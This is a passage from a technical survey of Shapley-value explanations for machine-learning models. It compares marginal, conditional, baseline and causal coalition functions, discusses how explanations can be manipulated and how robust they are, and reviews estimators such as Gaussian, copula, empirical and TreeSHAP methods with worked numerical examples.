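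This is compatible with the earlier results. The invariance that Frye and colleagues describe applies to models that agree on every input that can occur, and these two models disagree on a few. The bound by Miroshnikov and colleagues is an average over inputs, so it allows large changes for a tiny fraction of them. For discrete features, a simple bound also holds for each input:

|v_f(S) − v_g(S)| ≤ E|f(X) − g(X)| / P(X_S = x_S)

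A change to the model that is small on average can have a large effect on a conditional explanation only if the known values are rare. Conditional explanations are therefore hard to manipulate when the coalition is small and its values are common. Manipulation is easier when the person's known values are unusual or the coalition is large, since few inputs match many known values at once.

A second weakness is that nobody knows the density exactly. If an estimate gives impossible inputs some weight, the model's outputs for them affect the explanation again. Yeh and colleagues tested this on census data with a network they had deliberately biased by sex. They trained it further to reverse its dependence on sex for unlikely inputs, while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of test cases. The average credit for sex became negative with baseline and marginal values, and fell by more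 than half with two estimates of the conditional value.

The experiment does not show that exact conditional values would have changed this much. One of the two methods weighted random combinations of features by an estimated density. Yeh and colleagues kept the output of the classifier behind that estimate at 0.01 or more for numerical stability, so impossible combinations could still have received some weight. For the other method, they altered the surrogate, a second network that estimates the conditional values, rather than the model being explained, so that part tests whether someone can tamper with the explainer. The tampering would have been hard to detect because the surrogate's validation error only moved from 0.0278 to 0.0277.

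### Weighting by density

Yeh and colleagues propose an alternative, the joint baseline value, which multiplies the baseline value by the density of the input it uses:

j(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest) × p(x_S, x′_rest)

This meets their standard because j(S) depends on a single input and cannot change by more than the largest product of the model's change and the density. They also prove that j is the only coalition function that satisfies a set of axioms. For example, the function must be linear in both the model and the density, and a feature irrelevant to both must add nothing.

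In the census test, the credit for sex fell only slightly with this method. But the credits now add up to f(x)p(x) − f(x′)p(x′), which is hard to interpret. For the input (1,1) and the baseline (0,0) in the original four-row example, the credits are 9.5 and 10.5 and total 20, although the predictions differ by 50. Even if the model always outputs 10, explaining (1,0) against the baseline (0,0) gives feature 1 a credit of −3, only because (1,0) is the rarer input.

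Taufiq and colleagues object that the method explains the product of f and the density p instead of f. In their example, f = exp(x₁²/2) and the features are independent standard normals. Multiplying f by p cancels the x₁ terms, so the product depends only on x₂. Feature 1 then gets no credit, although it is the only feature the model uses.

An image experiment by Yeh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They removed the pixels with the most credit first and measured how quickly the result fell, so lower scores are better. The joint baseline method did better when the result was the output times the density (0.207 against 0.27), but the ordinary baseline method did better when it was the output alone (0.504 against 0.549).

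Taufiq and colleagues suggest another compromise, ManifoldShap. It draws the missing features as the marginal value does, discards any resulting input outside a chosen region, and averages the model's outputs on the rest. Changes to the model outside the region therefore have no effect, but the result can depend heavily on where the region ends. In the four-row example, if the region includes all four inputs, the credits for (1,1) are the marginal ones, 11 and 16. If it excludes the two inputs with a probability of 0.1, the credits are 12.5 each, and their total falls to 25 because the average output within the region is 35.

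### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still differ on whether to use marginal or conditional values. Jullum and colleagues say that marginal values are known to give misleading conclusions when features are highly dependent. Enouen and Liu restrict their analysis to conditional values, citing the off-manifold problem. Whitehouse and colleagues consider only marginal values in their work on confidence intervals and leave the conditional case to future work.

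In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) mainly use conditional values to explain agents, programs that learn to act by trial and error. When only some features of a situation are known, they average the agent's action probabilities over the matching situations it actually encounters. They justify this with the same squared-error argument used for other models. They also acknowledge the main argument for marginal values, that a feature the model never uses always gets zero credit.

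In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice affects the people who use explanations. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including marginal, conditional and fixed-baseline ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. Every version appeared in the same display, and some cases had no explanation. No version improved participants' performance, but explanations made them more confident in their decisions.

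This study only approximated the conditional version, by giving more weight to background cases close to the one being explained, so exact conditional values might have done better. The study also measured decisions, and an explanation can describe a model accurately without helping anyone decide whether a transaction is fraudulent. Still, there is little evidence so far that either version leads to better decisions in this kind of work.

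## Should a feature that the model never reads receive credit?

With marginal values, a feature that the model's formula never uses always gets zero credit. With conditional values, it can get as much credit as a feature the model does use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show this with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and two binary features that always agree, so that (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/2. For the input (1,1):

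| Known features | Conditional value | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| first only | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

If x₂ = 1, then x₁ = 1, so learning x₂ raises the conditional value to 1. Feature 2 adds 1/2 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its credit is 1/4, the same as feature 1's. With marginal values, feature 2 adds nothing in either order, and feature 1 gets the whole 1/2.

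The marginal result holds for any unused feature i. Adding i to a coalition S only replaces its random values with x_i, and the formula ignores i, so m(S ∪ {i}) = m(S). With conditional values, learning x_i can also change the probabilities of the other missing features, unless i is independent of all the other features or we already know them all. An unused feature gets credit only from coalitions that are missing a feature the model reads.

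A feature that the model never reads can also receive credit with real data. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model of disease progression to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven had nonzero conditional credits.

### Axioms for v and axioms for f

The example satisfies Shapley's dummy axiom, which gives zero to a player who adds nothing. Shapley's axioms concern v, and feature 2 adds 1/2 to the empty coalition, so it is not a dummy player even though the model never reads it. The other axioms also hold. For instance, the credits add up to 1/2, and the two features get the same credit because they make the same additions.

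Janzing and colleagues object that conditional values fail what they call sensitivity, the requirement that a feature get zero credit if the model f does not depend on it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) defines both versions of the Shapley value and calls the framework the only attribution method with four properties, one of which is "uninformativeness". That result does not guarantee that a feature missing from the model's formula gets no credit.

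Sundararajan and Najmi restate the axioms for f. Besides efficiency, they ask for the following:

- Dummy: a feature gets zero if changing its value never changes f.
- Linearity: the credits for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the credits for each model.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes f, and the two have equal values in both the explained input and the baseline, they get equal credit.
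- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point does not change the credits, provided the model is adjusted to match.
- Demand monotonicity: if raising a feature never lowers f, then raising its value in the explained input never lowers its credit.

They prove that, under minor technical conditions, only the single-baseline method satisfies this list. Marginal values average that method's results over many baselines. This preserves every property except symmetry, which then holds only if the reference distribution also treats the two features alike. The theorem therefore supports a fixed baseline more directly than it supports marginal values, and it does not establish which baseline to choose.

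The baseline method is also closer to conditioning than you would expect from the axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a distribution in which the features are independent and each one almost always has its baseline value, and otherwise has its value from the explained input. As the probability of the input's value approaches zero, the conditional credits under this distribution approach the baseline credits. The two methods differ in the population they average over, and only the population used for conditioning resembles the data.

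### Dropping a feature as an intervention

Another argument for marginal values is causal. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, do(X₁ = x₁) means that someone sets X₁ to the value x₁ instead of observing that value.

In the bus example, observing rain gave an expected journey of 35 minutes, partly because heavy traffic is more common on rainy mornings. The marginal value is the expected output when someone takes the data for a random morning and types "rain" into the model's weather field. The traffic field keeps its value, which is "heavy" on 40% of all mornings, so the marginal value is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 40 = 31 minutes.

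Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of an object, such as the actual weather, from the inputs that a program receives. Normally the inputs are copies of the true features, but we can change an input without changing the world. The inputs cause the output, and typing a new value into one field does not alter the others. The fields we leave alone therefore keep their usual joint distribution:

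E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)] = m(S)

Computing marginal values does not require knowing how weather and traffic affect each other. Janzing and colleagues conclude that these values, which Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation, are the right quantity. They also conclude that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating conditional values more accurately, such as that of Aas and colleagues, are conceptually flawed.

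Their derivation is correct for the question of what an input does to the output, but it does not prove that every explanation has to answer that question. A conditional value is a best guess from partial information, and that guess can use any feature that carries information, whether or not the feature affects the output.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, makes a stronger claim: that conditional values treat correlation as causation. Take the model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional credit of feature 1 is

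φ₁ = β₁x₁ + ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂) / 2

If β₁ = 0, the model does not use feature 1, but the feature still receives a credit of ρβ₂x₁ / 2. Rozenfeld observes that adding feature 1 first gives the credits we would expect if x₁ caused x₂, and adding feature 2 first gives the credits we would expect if x₂ caused x₁. The conditional Shapley value averages the two, as if each feature caused the other.

The algebra is right. Any Shapley value for two players averages over the two orders in which they can join, and each conditional value in the calculation requires only that the features are correlated. The error Rozenfeld describes arises when someone reads the credit as the effect of changing the feature, which is easy to do.

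### Linearity, monotonicity and symmetry

Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional credits are not linear in the model. Their example has two features, x and y, and three possible inputs. The inputs (1,1) and (1,2) each have a probability of almost one half, and (5,5), the explained input, is extremely rare. Since neither feature equals 5 anywhere else, knowing either one identifies the input, and the two features split the difference from the average equally:

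| Model | Average prediction | Output at (5,5) | Credit of x | Credit of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y² | 2.5 | 25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| x | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| y² + x | 3.5 | 30 | 13.25 | 13.25 |

The credits in this table are linear, since y's credits of 11.25 for the model y² and 2 for the model x add up to its credit of 13.25 for their sum. The claimed failure comes from giving each model only the feature it reads. Then y receives 22.5 for y² and nothing for x, which does not add up to 13.25. But Shapley's linearity axiom only compares games with the same players, and here the two games have different players.

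The example does show a practical problem, since conditional credits depend on which unused features the user includes. In the model f = x₁, feature 1 gets 1/2 if it is the only player, 1/4 if we add one exact copy of it, and 1/6 if we add two. Marginal credits stay the same however many unused features we add. To explain a forest tree by tree with conditional values, the user therefore has to include all the forest's features for every tree, even those the tree never uses.

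The monotonicity objection is sound. For the model 100x + y with three equally likely inputs, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1), the average prediction is 67.33.

| Explained input | Output | Conditional credit of y | Marginal credit of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 100 | 16.08 | −0.67 |
| (1,1) | 101 | −7.92 | 0.33 |

Raising y from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 but reduces the conditional credit of y by 24. This happens because y = 0 occurs only when x = 1, so it is strong evidence for a term that adds 100 to the output. If we add y first, learning y = 0 raises the expected output from 67.33 to 100, while learning y = 1 lowers it to 51. The credits are accurate as a measure of information, but someone who looked only at their signs would wrongly conclude that increasing y lowers the output.

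The dispute over symmetry is less important because it affects both kinds of value equally. Suppose the model is x + y, where x and y are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x is 2 with probability 0.9 and y is 2 with probability 0.1, then for the input (2,2), x receives a credit of 0.1 and y receives 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a violation, since the model treats the two features alike and their values are equal. Janzing and colleagues reply that the value further from its mean contributes more to an unusual output. This reply is convincing because the credits explain a difference from the average, and y = 2 is the unusual value.

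The same reply applies to another of their examples. Replacing √x + y with x + y makes the model more sensitive to x, but if x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the credit for x = 2 falls from 0.03 to 0 because 2 is the average value of x.

### Credit as information about the prediction

Those who defend conditional values accept that an unused feature can get credit, and some regard this as useful. Suppose a lender leaves a protected attribute, x₁, out of its model. The score is 100 if another feature, x₂, is 1, and 0 otherwise. With the probabilities of the four-row example, applicants with x₁ = 1 have an average score of 80 and the others an average of 20. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1:

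| | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 15 | 35 |
| Marginal | 0 | 50 |

The marginal credits describe the formula correctly, and the conditional credits show that x₂ is a proxy for the attribute the lender excluded. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason to explain features that are not in the model, but add that ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

A single coalition value would serve an auditor better than the Shapley value here. The normalised value of {x₁} is 80 − 50 = 30, the amount by which this group's average score exceeds the overall average. The Shapley value halves it because x₁ adds nothing once we know x₂. If the lender added more features with the same information, x₁ would receive even less credit, although the gap between the groups would stay the same.

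Whether such a gap is unfair is a separate question. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) classify definitions of fairness by how they require a protected attribute to be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, so a nonzero normalised value for the attribute alone shows a violation. Equalised odds requires independence only among people with the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing the attribute itself would not change the distribution of predictions. Earlier impossibility results show that a model cannot in general satisfy several of these criteria at once.

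Raskutti and colleagues also ask when a feature that is irrelevant to a function is irrelevant in the data as well, meaning that it adds no information once we know all the other features. They prove that the two kinds of irrelevance agree if the outcome is exactly f(X), the function is regular enough, and the other features do not determine the one in question. The last condition fails in the example with f = x₁, because feature 2 determines feature 1. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant in the data, even though it is the only feature the model reads. We could not learn which of the two features the formula uses from any amount of data from this population.

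### The experiments of 2019 and 2020

Chen and colleagues tried both kinds of value on real data. They call marginal credits "true to the model" and conditional credits "true to the data", and argue that the choice between them depends on the application.

One demonstration used a linear model trained on US health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index received zero marginal credit but nonzero conditional credit, and including it in the explanation made the other features relatively less important. The example shows that the two methods can disagree, but it doesn't determine which answer is better.

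In a second experiment, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending platform LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by credit and then set them to their average values one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

This comparison was almost certain to favor marginal credits. In a model that is linear on the log-odds scale, setting feature i to its mean μᵢ lowers the output by βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is its marginal credit, so replacing features in order of marginal credit gives the largest possible fall at every step. The procedure also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while the others stay the same. If the applicant's features affect each other in real life, the best advice could be different.

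Conditional values did better in the third experiment, which used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues selected 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus random noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group. When they ranked genes by the average size of their credits, the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 causal genes at every cutoff.

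This time the results were judged against the process that generated the data, not the fitted model. If the Lasso drops a causal gene in favour of a correlated one, the dropped gene gets zero marginal credit, so no marginal ranking can identify it. Conditional values give it some credit because it is correlated with the gene that the model kept. They also give credit to non-causal genes that are correlated with causal ones, so their success here was not guaranteed, unlike the marginal result on loans.

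Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Marginal credits identified more causal genes with the elastic net than with the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional credits for the Lasso. Preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. Changing the model may therefore be a faster way to improve the discovery of causes than changing the coalition function.

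Janzing and colleagues ran their own comparison in 2019, also with linear models. They took the true contribution of feature j to be αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), where αⱼ is its coefficient, and measured how far each kind of Shapley value was from it. Marginal values were closer, both on simulated Gaussian data and on smartphone motion data with 10,299 rows. But this formula is also the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so marginal values could differ from it only through sampling error. The experiment shows how much the two kinds of credit differ, but it would convince only someone who already accepted the marginal definition.

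Raskutti and colleagues advise against comparing methods on a benchmark unless the methods are known to target the same sense of irrelevance. By that standard, neither the loan test nor the test by Janzing and colleagues is evidence that one coalition function is better in general.

### Intervening on the world instead of the inputs

A third answer is that an unused feature deserves credit if it affects something the model reads. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the coalition function

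c(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

where the intervention changes the real features and not just the program's inputs. Changing one feature then also changes whatever it causes. The formula looks the same as the one used by Janzing and colleagues, but it no longer reduces to the marginal value, and it requires knowledge of how the features cause each other.

Their example of a causal chain is season, temperature and bicycle rentals. To put numbers on it, suppose a model reads only the temperature and predicts 100 more rentals for every extra degree. The average temperature is 10 degrees over the year, 3 in winter and 11 in autumn. On a day with 13 degrees, the prediction is 300 above average. Marginal credits are the same in both seasons, although 13 degrees is very warm for winter and only slightly warm for autumn:

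| Day at 13 degrees | Marginal: season, temperature | Causal: season, temperature | Causal, season always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 0, 300 | −350, 650 | −700, 1,000 |
| autumn | 0, 300 | 50, 250 | 100, 200 |

In this chain, conditional credits equal the causal credits in the third column. They differ if the model uses the cause instead of the effect. Suppose a model predicts hotel occupancy from the season alone. A cold day is evidence of winter, so temperature gets conditional credit. But cooling the air would not change the season, so temperature gets no causal credit.

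Conditional values also cannot distinguish features that affect each other from features that share a cause. Heskes and colleagues consider obesity and sleep apnoea, with a model that predicts hours of sleep from apnoea alone. Obesity gets causal credit if the two conditions affect each other, but not if they are correlated only because of a shared genetic predisposition. Obesity's conditional credit is the same in both cases.

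For the model f = x₁ with two identical features, this approach gives feature 2 a credit of 1/4 if x₂ causes x₁, and zero if x₁ causes x₂ or something else causes both. *RelShap* (2026) uses the same kind of asymmetry when one feature (the derived feature) is computed from another (the root). For a linear model, it transfers half of the derived feature's marginal credit to the root. A root can therefore get credit even if the model never reads it, while a derived feature that the model never reads gets none.

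The last column of the bicycle table uses an idea from a 2019 paper by Frye and colleagues, who average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. Their asymmetric Shapley values combine this restriction with ordinary conditional values, so they still give obesity credit when the only link is a shared cause. They also do not satisfy Shapley's symmetry axiom, and Heskes and colleagues point out a drawback. In a model of exclusive-or with independent, evenly distributed features, each feature gets 1/4 when the output is 1. If we declare that x₁ comes before x₂, even with a causal link of zero strength, the credits change to 0 and 1/2.

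The choice can change the conclusions of a study considerably. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) reports a simulation in which a genetic variable, G, is related to the outcome partly through another variable, D. The credits divide the share of the outcome's variation that the model explains, 0.88 in every case:

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
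| G | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| two other features | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

One of the other two features received zero credit with marginal values, and 0.02 and 0.04 with the other methods. A researcher who wants to know whether genes matter at all would get a very different impression from the first column than from the last.

### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

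The do-Shapley value, proposed by Jung and colleagues in 2022, drops the model from the definition. It uses E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], where Y is the real outcome. A feature that has no effect on the outcome, directly or through other features, gets zero credit even if a predictive model relies on it heavily.

Computing do-Shapley values requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and the effects must be computable from the available data. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is enough to check this second condition for each feature separately, instead of for all 2ⁿ coalitions. The paper also reduces the number of values to compute, because some coalitions have the same value. For example, if every causal path from x₁ to the outcome passes through x₃, setting x₁ makes no further difference once x₃ is set.

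*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) considers the opposite case, in which a good model must read a feature that carries no information about the outcome by itself. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes and carbohydrates both raise glucose, but the amount of carbohydrates eaten is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. In the paper's simulated population, 15% of patients are diabetic. With a glucose reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is 94% for a patient who ate 60 grams of carbohydrates and 2% for one who ate 100 grams, because the larger breakfast accounts for the high reading.

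Carbohydrates therefore tend to get negative credit when the patient ate a lot. This could suggest that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Martin and Haufe avoid the problem by observing the feature under study and intervening on the others:

E[Y | X_j, do(X_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S)]

If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it is no longer evidence of anything, and breakfast tells us nothing about diabetes, so breakfast receives no credit.

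This removes the misleading impression about diabetes, but the credits no longer explain the prediction. For the patient who ate 100 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast, the prediction is 13 percentage points below average. Ordinary conditional credits are about −30 points for carbohydrates and +17 for glucose, which add up to −13. The new method keeps the +17 and sets the other credit to zero, so the total has the wrong sign. To understand why the program gave a low probability, a doctor needs to know how much carbohydrate the patient ate.

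### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Recent authors mostly treat the unused-feature problem as a matter of which question one wants to answer. Sarpong and Commey write that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually "ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* accepts that marginal values have a principled causal meaning, but develops confidence intervals for conditional values. Raskutti and colleagues do not look for a universally correct definition of importance.

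Martin and Haufe argue that no method based only on observed data and a model trained on it is likely to remove spurious credit like that in the breakfast example, because causal knowledge generally cannot be recovered from observations alone. They acknowledge that their own method needs a causal graph, which often requires expert knowledge, and that it does not currently scale to many features.

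The package shapr, described by Jullum and colleagues, makes the causal options easier to try. A user can specify a partial causal order, group features whose order is unknown, and state which groups have an unobserved common cause. The program then computes asymmetric or causal Shapley values. The results depend on that information being right, and two users with different beliefs about the causes will get different credits for the same prediction.

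In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version that draws every missing feature separately, ignoring all dependence. The researchers suggest that explanations true to the model may be easier to understand than those based on complex distributions. But this version creates even more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal values do, so its clarity is not evidence that it is accurate.

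## How can the missing features be simulated from data?

The conditional value averages the model's output over a distribution that we usually don't know, so we estimate the value from a table of past inputs. The most direct estimate averages f over the rows that agree with x on every feature in S.

In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi turn this into an algorithm. It goes through the features in some order, deleting the rows that disagree with x on each feature and recording how much the mean output of the remaining rows changes. A feature's credit is its average change over all orders. A row that doesn't match a coalition can't match a larger one that contains it, so each step only has to search the remaining rows.

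Exact matching requires no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, and its estimate approaches the conditional value as the number of matching rows grows. It suits features with few categories, and the "categorical" option in the package shapr gets the same probabilities by counting. In a sample of 100 inputs from the four-row example, about 50 have x₁ = 1. Their outputs have a standard deviation of 16, so their mean typically differs from the correct value of 52 by about 2.3.

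Matching rows become scarce as the coalition grows. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows and ten independent yes-or-no features, with both answers equally likely. About 500 rows will match on one known feature, about 31 on five, and about 2 on nine.

With continuous features, even a single known value may appear in no other row. If x is not in the table, there may be no matching row, and then the estimate doesn't exist. If x is in the table but shares no values with any other row, all features get equal credit, as we saw earlier.

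Sundararajan and Najmi point out that tiny changes to the data can cause this. Their linear model of diabetes progression has a coefficient of 399 for body mass index and doesn't use sex at all, yet adding a little noise to the data would give both features identical credit. They also tried accepting rows within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of x on each known feature. The credits depended on the tolerance, and it was unclear which one to use.

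### Gaussian distributions and copulas

Another approach is to fit a probability distribution to the table and draw the missing features from it. For each coalition, a program draws K sets of missing values z₁, …, z_K given x_S, combines each with the known values, and averages the outputs:

v̂(S) = (1/K) Σ f(x_S, z_k)

This estimate has two sources of error. Random error from using only K draws shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. In the four-row example with x₁ = 1 known, 1,000 draws give a typical error of 0.5. Error from fitting the wrong distribution stays the same however many values we draw.

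The simplest choice is a multivariate Gaussian. Aas and colleagues estimate its means and covariances from the training data, then draw the missing features from the conditional distributions defined earlier. This is fast but captures only dependence reflected in the covariances.

For example, let x₁ be standard normal, let x₂ = x₁², and let the model be f = x₁ + x₂. If x₁ = 2, then x₂ = 4, so v({1}) = 6. But x₂ is just as large for negative x₁ as for positive x₁, so their covariance is zero. The Gaussian method therefore draws x₂ around its overall mean of 1 and estimates v({1}) as 3. About a quarter of the values it draws for x₂ are negative, which is impossible for a square.

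A copula describes how features depend on each other, separately from how each is distributed on its own. The Gaussian copula method of Aas and colleagues has three steps:

1. Replace each value with the standard normal value of the same rank, so that the median becomes 0, for example.
2. Treat the converted features as multivariate Gaussian and draw the missing ones given the known ones.
3. Convert the draws back, using the observed distribution of each feature.

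The draws now stay within each feature's observed range, so the negative squares disappear. The estimate of v({1}) is still 3 because the converted features are also uncorrelated. Both methods require the user to first encode categorical features such as occupation as numbers.

### Weighting similar rows

Aas and colleagues' third method, which shapr calls "empirical", uses all the rows but gives more weight to those that resemble x on the known features. The squared distance between x and row i is

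D² = (x_S − xⁱ_S)ᵀ C_S,S⁻¹ (x_S − xⁱ_S) / |S|

This is a scaled version of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences in standard deviations and allows for correlation. If two features normally rise together, a row in which one is higher than in x and the other lower counts as especially distant. Dividing by |S| keeps distances comparable between small and large coalitions. The weights and the estimate are

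wᵢ = exp(−D² / 2σ²) and v̂(S) = Σ wᵢ f(x_S, xⁱ_rest) / Σ wᵢ

To save time, the program can leave out the rows with the smallest weights, which together might make up 10% of the total. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the example with x₂ = x₁², where the correct value is 6, it has these effects:

| Bandwidth σ | Expected estimate of v({1}) | Equivalent number of equally weighted rows, out of 1,000 |
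|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.93 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 4.76 | 145 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 445 |
| very large | 3.00 | 1,000 |

A small bandwidth gives little bias but relies on few rows, so the estimate is noisy. A very large one gives every row the same weight and returns the marginal value.

Aas and colleagues choose the bandwidth σ with a criterion that favours a close fit and penalises flexibility. Doing this for every coalition and every explained input is slow, so they also try two alternatives: choosing one σ per coalition size, and fixing σ at 0.1.

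This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs rows close to x. When many features are known, hardly any row is close on all of them. Aas and colleagues therefore also combine two methods, weighting rows when at most three features are known and using the Gaussian or the copula when more are known. They chose the limit of three informally, after seeing how the methods performed.

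### The simulations of 2019

On real data, nobody knows the correct conditional values. Aas and colleagues therefore generated data from distributions they knew. In their hardest test, ten features followed a skewed distribution with frequent extreme values, chosen to resemble a set of bank data. The outcome was a sum of step functions of nine features plus a little noise, and the tenth feature had no effect on it. They fitted a boosted tree model to 2,000 rows, explained 100 new predictions, and repeated this ten times. The table shows the average absolute error per Shapley value:

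| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| independence (original Kernel SHAP) | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| weighted rows, σ = 0.1 | 0.307 |
| weighted rows, then copula | 0.236 |
| weighted rows, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

The best combination had 83% less error than the independence method. The Gaussian method did better than the copula method even though the features were skewed, so allowing for the shape of each feature's distribution did not help here.

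The "true" Shapley values in this test follow the conditional definition. The independence method estimates marginal values, so its error of 1.182 mostly reflects the difference between the two definitions. It would have been close to correct if marginal values had been the reference. The table can help someone who has already chosen conditional values pick an estimator, but it is not evidence for choosing conditional values.

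In tests with three features, the independence method was the least accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05, when the features were Gaussian and the model was linear. When the features formed two clusters, weighting rows was more accurate than the Gaussian and copula methods, especially if the clusters were far apart. If a single Gaussian is fitted to two distant clusters, many of its draws fall in the empty space between them.

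Aas and colleagues also explained a model of mortgage default with 28 features. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most according to the combined method lowered it most according to the independence method. The correct answer is not known here, but a bank could give this customer opposite explanations depending on the method.

### Why TreeSHAP's path averages differ

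TreeSHAP did no better than the independence method, although its path-dependent version is meant to estimate conditional values. The algorithm follows the branch that x takes when a split uses a known feature, but follows both branches when the feature is missing, weighting each by the share of training rows that went down it.

These shares take account of the splits higher up in the tree, but not of known features that appear lower down or not at all. In the four-row example, two trees can represent exactly the same model, one splitting on x₁ first and the other on x₂ first. For the input (1,1), they give:

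| | v({1}) | v({2}) | Credit of feature 1 | Credit of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that splits on x₁ first | 52 | 45 | 17 | 10 |
| Tree that splits on x₂ first | 40 | 54 | 6.5 | 20.5 |
| Conditional value | 52 | 54 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Marginal value | 40 | 45 | 11 | 16 |

In the first tree, a row reaches the split on x₂ only after the split on x₁. If we know that x₁ = 1, the branch shares are 80% and 20%, which are the correct conditional probabilities. If we know only that x₂ = 1, the algorithm still divides the weight equally at the split on x₁, so it does not account for x₂ = 1 making x₁ = 1 more likely. Each tree therefore gives the conditional value for one feature and the marginal value for the other. Which feature appears more important depends on the order of the splits, even though the trees make the same predictions.

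Sundararajan and Najmi report that Scott Lundberg, who created SHAP, described the implicit assumption as features following "the distribution generated by the tree". That distribution depends on how the tree grew. Another departure from the conditional definition is that a feature the tree never splits on gets no credit, however well it predicts the other features.

Amoukou, Brunel and Salaun (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, describe how to calculate v(S) correctly for a tree. A tree gives the same output everywhere in a leaf, so v(S) is the sum of each leaf's output times the probability of landing in that leaf given x_S. They tested TreeSHAP on a tree trained on 10,000 rows with three Gaussian features, for which they could calculate the conditional expectations exactly. TreeSHAP's estimates were far from the correct values.

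Their own estimate was very close. For each leaf that x_S does not rule out, it uses the share of training rows in the leaf among those whose known features lie within the leaf's limits. This is exact matching with a tolerance set by the tree. In the four-row example with x₂ = 1 known, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8, which give the correct value of 54.

The shares do not always add up to 1, and the paper's correction can introduce an error. Amoukou and colleagues apply a softmax, which exponentiates the shares before rescaling them. Taken literally, this would change 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.35 and 0.65 and lower the estimate to 49.4. Dividing the shares by their sum instead would leave correct probabilities unchanged. The paper's estimate also gives no credit to features the tree never uses, because they do not affect the limits of any leaf.

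### Vine copulas

The Gaussian copula can be inaccurate for unusual inputs because it treats low and high values symmetrically and makes it unlikely that two features are extreme together. Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021) show this with abalone measurements in *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*. For a very light shell, the Gaussian copula drew body measurements that do not occur with such a shell in the data, because small values of these features are more closely linked than the copula allows.

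A vine copula builds the joint distribution from copulas for two features at a time. The first layer links neighbouring features in a chain. Later layers link features that are further apart, given the ones between them. Ten features need 45 of these pair copulas, and each can have a different shape. With flexible shapes, a vine can also represent relationships like the one between x₁ and x₁².

Aas, Nagler and colleagues keep the number of parameters manageable by assuming that the dependence between two features, given the features between them in the vine, has the same shape whatever values those in-between features take. This assumption would fail if, for example, the vine linked weight and blood pressure given age, and the two rose together in young patients but not in older ones.

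Drawing values from a vine is slow, so they also propose a method that reweights existing rows. The weight of row k is

r_k = p(z_k | x_S) / p(z_k)

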